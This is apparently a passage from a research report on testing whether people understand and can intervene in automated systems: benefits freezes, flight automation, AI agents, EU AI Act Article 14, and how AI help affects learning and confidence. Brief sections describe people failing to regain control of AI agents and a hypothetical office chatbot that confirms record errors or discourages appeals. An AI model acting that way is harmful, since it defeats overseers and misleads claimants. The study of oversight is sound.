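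Wider experience didn't always help. In a second experiment, students who had to reach a new target in every block saw more combinations than students with a constant target, but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24). Buchner and colleagues suspect that the students with changing targets saw too many combinations to remember.

In the critique, the 38 students were on target in an average of 7.6 of 30 rounds in the first block and about 9 in the second. Buchner and colleagues also simulated a manager who hired 900 workers every time and ignored the output, and she averaged 10.3. Someone who always hired the best number would be on target about 25 times, according to the equation. The students did slightly worse than the manager who ignored the output, though Berry and Broadbent's participants had scored somewhat higher. An intervention test needs both of these reference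 scores, one for a fixed habit and one for full knowledge of the rule, so that readers can interpret a score of 9.

In later experiments, Berry and Broadbent found that whether people who can control a system also have explicit knowledge of it depends on how obvious the link is between a decision and its effect. That link is probably not very obvious to a claimant whose file freezes weeks after she sent her report.

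### Pilots and the flight computer

Unlike the people who tried to run the sugar factory, airline pilots have trained on their automation and use it every working day. Many of them still have gaps in their knowledge that routine flights don't reveal. In 1994, Sarter and Woods published an experiment on the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner along a programmed route. The system has many modes and sometimes switches between them by itself.

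The 20 participants were 14 pilots who averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind and six who were finishing their training. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both co-pilot and air traffic control. Sarter and Woods had already surveyed pilots and watched training sessions to find out which situations confused them, and they built those situations into the flight.

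Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks. Four of these were about how the computer normally behaves, such as which modes it displays during takeoff, and three were about unusual situations. Just before takeoff, for example, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles, reversing the engines and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which at that speed would push the levers forward again. Four gave the right answer immediately, though one of them didn't know why the step was necessary.

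The researchers also asked pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly ordered a change of course. Three pilots knew all three ways and seven knew none. When the signal that guides the plane down to the runway failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display from which the indications had disappeared. Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) suggests that such lapses are common. It found that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly highlights each one.

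Some of these tasks were questions about what a pilot would do, so the experiment was partly a test of knowledge. It still shows how successful habits can hide a gap in that knowledge. Half of the experienced pilots had difficulty using the most automated mode to fly outward along a line from a radio beacon. But 13 of the 14 preferred a simpler, faster mode for this task, so an observer on an ordinary flight would have seen them do it well.

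Sarter and Woods asked their questions during quiet parts of the flight, without stopping it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of a changing situation, developed a method in which researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't anticipate, blank the displays, and ask what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The method can show whether an operator who eventually succeeded knew what was going on at the time. But it relies on memory, and a good operator may not memorise a number she can read off a screen.

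The method would suit the benefits test. The researchers could stop the simulated website just after the office freezes the file, hide the page, and ask the worker what her file's status is, what caused it, and whether reporting 1,900 next month would cause another freeze. (It would not, because 1,900 is only 5% less than 2,000.) The final score alone would not show whether a worker didn't know her file was frozen or knew but couldn't get it released.

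### The Alien Zoo

*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) tested whether explanations help people control an unfamiliar system. Participants looked after a pack of aliens and chose how many leaves of five plants to feed them, up to six of each. A model then made the pack grow or shrink. In one version, the pack grew faster with more leaves of one plant, up to five, but only if the meal included one or two leaves of a second plant and at least four of a third. In an easier version, the third plant didn't matter.

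Everyone played 12 rounds and saw a summary of their choices after every second round. Half also saw a counterfactual explanation, which was a different meal that would have had a better result.

| | Three plants matter | Two plants matter |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 39 | 43 |
| Larger packs with explanations | From round 9 | From round 5 |
| Average correct judgments of which plants mattered, without and with explanations | 1.9 and 3.0 | 3.0 and 3.2 |

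Explanations clearly helped people control both versions. In the harder one, the packs of everyone without explanations had shrunk to the minimum of two aliens by the last round. But in the easier one, people with explanations were not significantly better than the others at naming the plants that mattered, though a study this size could have missed a small difference.

One likely reason is that people could copy the meals in the explanations. The model never changed and the goal was always a bigger pack, so a meal that would have worked in round 4 would also work in round 5. Kuhl and colleagues therefore seem too generous in treating pack size as an indirect measure of understanding. A fairer test would remove the explanations after the last round and set a new goal, such as shrinking the pack to exactly ten.

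### Correcting AI agents

A person can tell an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself, that something is wrong and leave it to find the fault. The sugar factory didn't allow this. In one of the three experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the person noticed that measurements were 0.05 mm apart, although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. An agent then corrected the code. The person needed to know what the measurements should look like, but not how the program worked. However, the person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in the three experiments.

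*Atria Dawn* (2026) suggests that people now usually intervene by guiding the agent instead of doing the work themselves. People who had worked with agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76.0% of the tasks, and the agents recovered without help in 23.0%. People most often added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of tasks and took over completely in 0.7%. These figures rely on memory, and people may remember their own contributions better than the agent's.

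Getting a good result from an agent is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than getting one from the sugar factory. A person who diagnosed the problem probably understood something about the system, but one who repeated what she wanted may have understood only her own goal. Researchers should record which she did.

Counting interventions doesn't show whether people can get the outcome they want. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calculates how often people intervene by dividing the number of times they take control by the total number of actions, human and agent. A low figure could mean that the agent was doing well or that the person had stopped watching.

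### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

European law will soon require that people be able to intervene in some automated systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do certain things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each of them corresponds to a test that researchers could run with caseworkers:

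| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Predict its output for unusual households and find seeded errors |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Judge cases with and without its recommendation, including some where it is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Say what a risk score implies about a household and what it doesn't |
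| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Release a file that it froze by mistake |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halt a batch of wrong freezes before the payments stop |

The last two are intervention tests. The article doesn't set a score that overseers have to reach, so a provider could presumably point to a stop button and a manual without showing that anyone can use them in time. It also protects claimants only indirectly, because the overseer is the one who must be able to intervene. The invented freeze may not be covered, since the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that had learned from past fraud cases which files to freeze would be covered.

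None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of them, partly because the technical standards were not ready. That law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

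### Success without understanding, and failure with it

Someone can pass an intervention test by habit, like the simulated manager who always hired 900 workers, or by copying, like a parent who ranks schools well by using a neighbour's list. Researchers can make this harder by changing the starting point and the goal so that no single routine works every time. They can also ask people to predict what each action will do before they take it. The worker could get her file released by luck if she uploads every document she has. If she instead uploads her payslips and correctly predicts that the office will release the file, she probably knows the release rule.

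Failure is harder to interpret, because a person may understand the system but have no power over it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examined 695 incidents in which something went wrong between people and AI agents. In 60, people had evidence of a problem but not enough time to prevent the immediate harm. In another 42, somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand the work to a human, but didn't regain control. A better explanation of the agent probably wouldn't have been enough in these 102 cases. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often attempts to intervene succeed.

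Similarly, the worker may know that she needs to send two payslips, but her employer may take six weeks to issue them. To separate such obstacles from ignorance of the rules, researchers could give the same task, with the same website and time limit, to people who know every rule. Suppose 60% of these experts and 45% of claimants get the file released within the simulated month. Most of the claimants' failures would then be due to the office's procedure, and a better explainer could raise their success rate by about 15 percentage points at most. To help the rest, the office would have to change how it releases files.

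## Should people be tested with the AI or without it?

Suppose claimants of the invented benefits office average 90% on a prediction test with a chatbot open and 45% on a similar test without it. One could argue for using the first score because claimants have their phones with them when they file their reports, and we judge accountants on work they do with a calculator. Someone who prefers the second score could reply that claimants who know so little on their own can't check what the chatbot tells them.

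### Otto's notebook

The classic argument for the first position comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They hold that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

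Clark and Chalmers respond to the objection that a notebook or calculator, unlike a brain, can be left at home. They answer that the tool only has to be there when the person needs it, and that brains also stop working properly at times, for example when people are asleep or drunk. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga with part of her brain switched off.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. A claimant's chatbot could easily have the first two features, but it lacks the fourth because it writes answers she has never seen before. The third is a bigger problem, because a claimant who trusts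 her chatbot as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook will miss the chatbot's mistakes. Popple (2026) objects to the original argument on related grounds in *The Write Kind of Memory*, arguing that human memory regulates what it retrieves and a notebook doesn't.

Researchers who want to know whether the mother understands the rule can let her use a calculator but not a chatbot. A calculator will work out a percentage change, but she has to know which of her income figures to divide by, whereas a chatbot can also supply the rule.

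With a chatbot open, she can also paste in every question and copy the answers. If claimants average 90% with the chatbot and the chatbot gets 92% by itself, the test mostly measured the chatbot. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to practise and the other to avoid practising.

### If the chatbot is down, wrong or run by the office

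Outages are probably the least serious of these problems. If a claimant is right 90% of the time with the chatbot and 45% without it, and the chatbot is down 2% of the time, she will still be right about 89% of the time. She can also often wait for it to come back. Her unaided score matters more if she has to answer at once, such as when a caseworker phones, or if she loses the chatbot for good because she can no longer afford it.

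Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. They say he believes the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. By the same reasoning, a claimant whose chatbot leaves out the freeze has a false belief about the office. A test with the chatbot open will detect this belief, as long as the chatbot makes the same mistakes during the test as it does outside. But the test won't show whether she could have found the mistake herself. To find it before her payment stops, she needs either some knowledge that didn't come from the chatbot or the habit of looking up the published rules.

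The problem is worse if the office runs the chatbot. Suppose the office's records show one child instead of two. A chatbot that reads the same records will confirm the error. The office could also change overnight what the chatbot tells every claimant, or have it discourage appeals. If the claimant and the chatbot form one mind, the office would then be changing part of that mind. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but they suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

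The aided score therefore better predicts whether claimants will get next month's report right, at least while the chatbot is accurate. The unaided score is better evidence of whether they could hold the office to its own rules. It also better fits Kulveit and colleagues' wish that people be able to navigate institutions on their own.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Even someone who accepts the extended mind might want to know how using an AI affects the part of the mind inside the head. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then took the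 AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second experiment added a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Final three problems, no AI | People in the analysis | Solved, after AI help and without it | Skipped, after AI help and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
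| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

People did better while they had the AI and worse once it was gone, after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only 6 from the group with it, presumably because weaker participants could use the AI's answers to pass. In the second experiment, they used the pretest to exclude people instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

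It is also unclear how much ability people lost. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in each experiment the gap in skipping was about half the size of the gap in solving. Some people may have been able to do the problems but not bothered. This is quite plausible, since an AI had just been doing the problems for them and they weren't being paid for right answers. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately, so the effect might fade within hours. Testers who measure unaided performance just after removing the AI may therefore be partly measuring people's annoyance at losing it.

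The harm was greatest among people who used the AI mainly to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had done this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been weaker or less keen to begin with, and a pretest of three easy problems can't rule this out.

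Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to learning how a system works. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower (p = .01) and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

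The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, and they probably learned from it. An explainer that removes every difficulty could similarly leave claimants with no practice at working out why a payment has stopped.

Within the AI group, average quiz scores ranged from 24% for four people who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code to 86% for two who had it write code and then asked questions until they understood the code. Seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and again people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

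*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of AI help at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a tutor version, which gave hints but not the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

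| Compared with pupils without AI | Practice problems solved with AI | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

A school that looked only at the practice sessions would have concluded that both chatbots were very successful. The tutor avoided most of the harm, but its pupils did no better on the test despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

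### When the learning lasts

AI help can improve how well people later do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Some could use any AI they liked, and the others could use none. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, although they had rated their own knowledge no higher than the other group did.

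Each test had only five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question. Students in the AI group were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. Even so, the result fits with other research. Across 22 estimates they gathered from 13 other randomized experiments, the average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish school was among the exceptions, with a loss of 0.19.

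Differences in what people use the AI for seem to explain much of the disagreement. The undergraduates mostly asked it to explain concepts, and those who did so kept more of their gains than those who had it draft their essays. This is mildly encouraging for a benefits office, because a claimant who asks "How does the freeze work?" may learn more than one who asks "Will you freeze my file this month?" However, a claimant is likely to have the second question.

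The most striking favourable case comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

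Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these ideas. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same ideas without help.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
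| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's, so this was a forward prediction test with new cases and no AI. The four grandmasters together went from 25% to 47% correct. But the sample was very small, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary positions. The players may only have learned to look for odd moves, or the later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It shows that an AI may be able to teach experts something they can use alone. That may not carry over to claimants, who don't have a world champion's memory for patterns or the patience to spend hours on one letter.

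### Delayed tests and new cases

A delayed test is given some time after people last use the AI. The delay matters because people forget. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, even the scores of students without AI fell from 56.3% to 49.5% in a week. A claimant who reports her income monthly needs to remember the rule for at least a month. Harm from AI help can also last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a chess-training study in which players who could use AI at any time learned less, and the difference remained weeks after training ended. Some of these players asked for help even though they knew it was bad for their chess.

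A transfer test asks people to use what they learned on cases that differ from the ones they practised. Liu and colleagues' fraction tests were partly familiar, because one of the three final problems was an exact repeat. AI can improve people's work without improving transfer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to knowledge or transfer.

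For the benefits office, a simple transfer test would be to change the rule. Suppose the office announces that it will now freeze files when income changes by more than 15% instead of 20%. A claimant who understood the old rule can work out that a rise from 1,600 to 1,900, which used to be safe, will now freeze her file, while one who has only memorised which households got paid will probably get this wrong.

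A ban on AI during a test is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25% did so in the second, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. If an online test only asks claimants not to use a chatbot, some scores recorded as unaided could come from people who used one.

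Researchers can also run both versions, as a trial of AI-simplified texts did with open-book and closed-book groups. Whichever they choose, readers need the following details to interpret a score:

| Choice | What the tester should report |
|---|---|
| AI present or absent | Which AI people could use, who runs it and how well it scores alone, or how the researchers enforced the ban |
| Immediate or delayed | How long after the last use of the AI people took the test, and whether they knew they would lose it |
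| Familiar or new cases | How many test cases people had already seen, and how the others differed from those they practised |

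## Does help from an AI explainer raise test scores or only confidence?

The mother in the benefits example will plan her month around the payment if she is sure that a pay rise won't freeze her file, but she may phone the office first if she has doubts. An AI explainer that raises her confidence much more than her knowledge can therefore leave her worse off, even though it has taught her something.

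### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated claimant says she is 70% sure of an answer, she is right about 70% of the time. The simplest measure of a mismatch is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers correct

Suppose claimants take a test about the freeze without help. They get 50% of the answers right and are on average 50% sure of their answers, so their overconfidence is 0. After a session with the office's chatbot, a similar group gets 54% right but is 75% sure. The chatbot has raised scores by 4 points and overconfidence from 0 to 21 points. If scores had also risen to 75%, the extra confidence would have been justified.

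The average difference between confidence and score can be 0 even when a person badly misjudges which of her answers are right. A claimant might be 90% sure of the five answers she gets wrong and 10% sure of the five she gets right. Her mean confidence and her score would both be 50%, but she would act on her errors and doubt what she knows. Researchers can detect this by grouping answers by stated confidence and checking how many in each group are right.

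The subtraction also works only if people state their confidence as a chance of being right. Many studies instead use a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, so researchers can tell whether confidence rose but not whether it is too high.

### Chatting with an explainer or reading a fixed explanation

A chatbot can answer a person's own questions, so it seems likely to teach more than a fixed page. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants judged each application alone, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications.

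One group saw only the prediction. The other four could also see five kinds of explanation, such as which facts mattered most and what would have changed the result. One of these groups used a tabbed dashboard, one used a chat with preset questions to click, one used a version of that chat that referred back to their own reasons, and one used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that they could ask anything.

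He and colleagues measured perceived understanding with statements such as "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations." They measured demonstrated understanding by asking people which three facts had most influenced their own decision and comparing these with the facts that had most influenced the AI. This is an odd test, because someone can know which facts influenced the AI most and still base their own decision on others.

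He and colleagues' results don't support their abstract's claim that chat gave people a better understanding and more trust than the dashboard. Neither perceived understanding nor trust differed significantly between the dashboard and the two clickable chats. People in these three groups did score higher than people without explanations on one of three trust measures, how understandable and predictable they found the AI. On the test of demonstrated understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations.

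The clearest effect was on reliance. The first row of figures below covers cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Clickable chat | Chat with own reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the right answer | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

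People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long on the study as people with no explanations, and they gave up nearly all their right answers when the AI disagreed. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the AI, which was 70% accurate. He and colleagues recruited the GPT-4 group later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

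They suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. Some of their data fit this, because people who rated their understanding higher were more likely to abandon right answers. The explanations made people agree with the AI more, but confidence in the decisions did not differ significantly between the groups.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues ran a better test of understanding in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (May 2026). They gave 42 people a model that predicted hourly bike rentals. They had deliberately trained it on too little data, and it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw graphs of how each input affected the prediction. One group could also ask a chatbot about the graphs, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers.

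After 16 practice cases with feedback, the researchers took away the chatbot and the page. Participants predicted rentals for new cases, then answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

| | Chatbot | Fixed questions and answers | Chance level or model's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model correct | .50 | .47 | .20 |
| Questions about its errors correct | .34 | .31 | .17 |
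| Average prediction error (bikes) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result much, because the differences were small. That is too confident for a preliminary study with about 20 people per group. Their statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points on the questions about the model, so the chatbot could be a good deal better than the fixed page, or somewhat worse. Participants also made only modest use of the help. Because everyone had some kind of help, the study can't show whether either kind raised scores.

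An older experiment did find an advantage for dialogue, although it used no language model. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, April 2024) compared two ways of teaching people about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions and read the answers one at a time in a chat window. The other got all the explanations at once in a report. Without help, both groups then predicted the model's output for ten people.

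The dialogue group predicted significantly better (p = .004), but its perceived understanding and its confidence in its final predictions were not significantly higher. An office that only asked claimants how well they understood would have missed the explainer's benefit.

Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a meaningless attribute the researchers had planted. This is a sensible check on attention, but it also removes some of the people who learned least. If one format produced more of these people, the comparison between formats would be biased.

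Within the dialogue group, people who asked more about single attributes predicted better (r = 0.51). The people who predicted best made particular use of a question about what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, yet they rated it the least useful. The correlation may only reflect that abler people ask more of these questions. Still, a designer who dropped the lowest-rated question from the benefits chatbot might remove "What if I reported 1,900 instead?" even though it may help people predict.

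### More control, less perceived understanding

Interactive explainers often give people more information as well as more control, so a better score could come from either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a study from Karlsruhe published in April 2026. They had 64 students spend half an hour working out how a model used five facts, labelled only A to E, to sort cases into two classes. The students could request as many counterfactual explanations as they liked.

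For one group, the program always generated these explanations with the same settings. For a second, it randomly varied which facts it prioritized changing. The third group set these priorities with sliders. Participants answered test questions about which facts mattered, what the model would do with new cases, and which change would reverse its output.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Sliders |
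|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Perceived understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence about which facts mattered (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Students with fixed settings rated their understanding of the algorithm significantly higher than students with sliders did, by more than a point out of seven, but the two groups' test scores differed little, and not significantly. Kölmel and colleagues see a possible illusion of explanatory depth in the group with the least control. Alternatively, the slider group may have had more to understand. The students rated how well they understood "the application's algorithm", and those with sliders may have counted the sliders as part of it.

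### Simpler texts

The best evidence that AI help can raise scores comes from a much simpler kind of explainer, one that rewrites a difficult text. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini simplify 31 short texts while trying to keep all the information. The 4,563 participants had no background in the subject they read about. Some read the original texts, some the simplified ones, and some both. After each text, participants answered two five-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

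With the text still in view, people who read the originals got 44.3% of the answers right, and people who read the simplified versions got 48.2%. The gain of 3.9 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). It varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical research papers | 14.6 |
| Finance, such as tax and employment | 5.5 |
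| Aerospace and computing | 3.8 |
| Law, such as housing and contracts | 3.5 |

Of the subjects tested, law and finance are the most similar to the rules of a benefits office, and the gain for law is about a third of a question on a ten-question test. Guidroz and colleagues call the gains in law, finance and technology significant. But the margin of error for the medical papers was about 6 points either way, and if the margins for the other three subjects were similar, their ranges would include zero. The average gain over all subjects is much more certain than the gain for law.

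The largest gain was 38 percentage points, on a question about a lung disease. The original text was hard because of its vocabulary. It described gas exchange as "impaired", which Gemini changed to say that the lungs cannot exchange gases properly. Legal texts may be hard for a different reason. Even if a chatbot puts the 20% rule in everyday words, the mother still has to do the calculation correctly.

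Confidence rose by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2. Guidroz and colleagues contrast significant rises in five subjects, including law, finance, biology and literature, with the modest gains in accuracy. They conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. That is probably true, but their data are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The rise is 6% of the length of the scale, not wildly out of proportion to the 3.9-point gain in accuracy. The study also measured changes in confidence much more precisely than changes in accuracy, so it could detect smaller effects on confidence. The scale ran from "very unconfident" to "very confident", so it can't show whether the readers were overconfident.

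Other groups had to answer after the text had disappeared. Their scores were up to about 9 points lower, whichever version they had read, but the gain from simplification stayed at about 4 points. This means that people remembered more of the simpler text, at least for the minute or so before the questions, and didn't just find the answers in it faster. Simplification generally raised confidence less than it did with the text in view.

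### Confidence in wrong answers

People's confidence can rise even when AI help lowers their scores. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from a language model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

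In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined only 6% and 3%. Across all the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers wouldn't lower the share of right answers, so many people must also have given up right answers, or never looked for them, because the AI offered a different one.

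One of the experiments also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Half of the participants in it gained ten cents for every right answer and lost ten cents for every wrong one. Treating the ratings as percentages gives a rough measure of overconfidence:

| | Mean confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% | 2 |
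| AI, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% | 66 |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | 5 |
| AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% | 57 |

Without AI, people were well calibrated on average. They knew little about these films and were aware of it. With AI, they were about two and a half times as confident and about a third as accurate.

However, the 66 points depend heavily on which questions were chosen. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to be about 75% sure of its answers, and would be well calibrated on ordinary questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that some more advanced models often answered most of their questions correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears as much when the advice is usually right. Its disappearance would do less harm in that case. Their experiments show that people get little warning from their own confidence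 when a chatbot fails, but don't measure how often chatbots fail.

Money helped a little, raising the accuracy of people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for advice slightly less often. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the money before every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% without money, while people without AI declined 41%, up from 32%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. A claimant has more than ten cents at stake and might be more careful, but that is a guess.

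In the experiment that asked people to rate their confidence, those without AI or money declined only 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for ratings encouraged people to guess. A tester who wants to know both how sure claimants are and how often they would admit ignorance may need to ask two separate groups.

### Explanations and better decisions

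Individual experiments like these are easy to cherry-pick. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people made decisions with a right answer. He measured effects using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

| Comparison | Difference | Average person in the first group does better than |
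|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | About 70% of the second group |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | About 54% of the second group |

If explanations made no difference, the last figure would be 50%. They do seem to help, but most of the improvement over no help comes from the AI's advice. The small added benefit of explanations is doubtful because it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

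The meta-analysis measures decisions, though, and people can decide well by copying an AI they don't understand. Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict a model's output, because he wanted comparable tasks, so his results can't establish whether explanations improve people's mental models. They show that a benefits office shouldn't treat a caseworker's better decisions as evidence that she learned from the explanations, unless it compares her with caseworkers who had the same AI without explanations.

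### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Guidroz and colleagues compared simple texts with hard ones, and found the largest gains where the originals were hardest. Kruschel, He, Kölmel and their colleagues mostly compared different ways of presenting much the same explanations. Someone who already has clear graphs and a page of answers may have little left to learn from a chatbot. A null result in such a study means that it detected no added benefit from the new format, not that explanations are useless.

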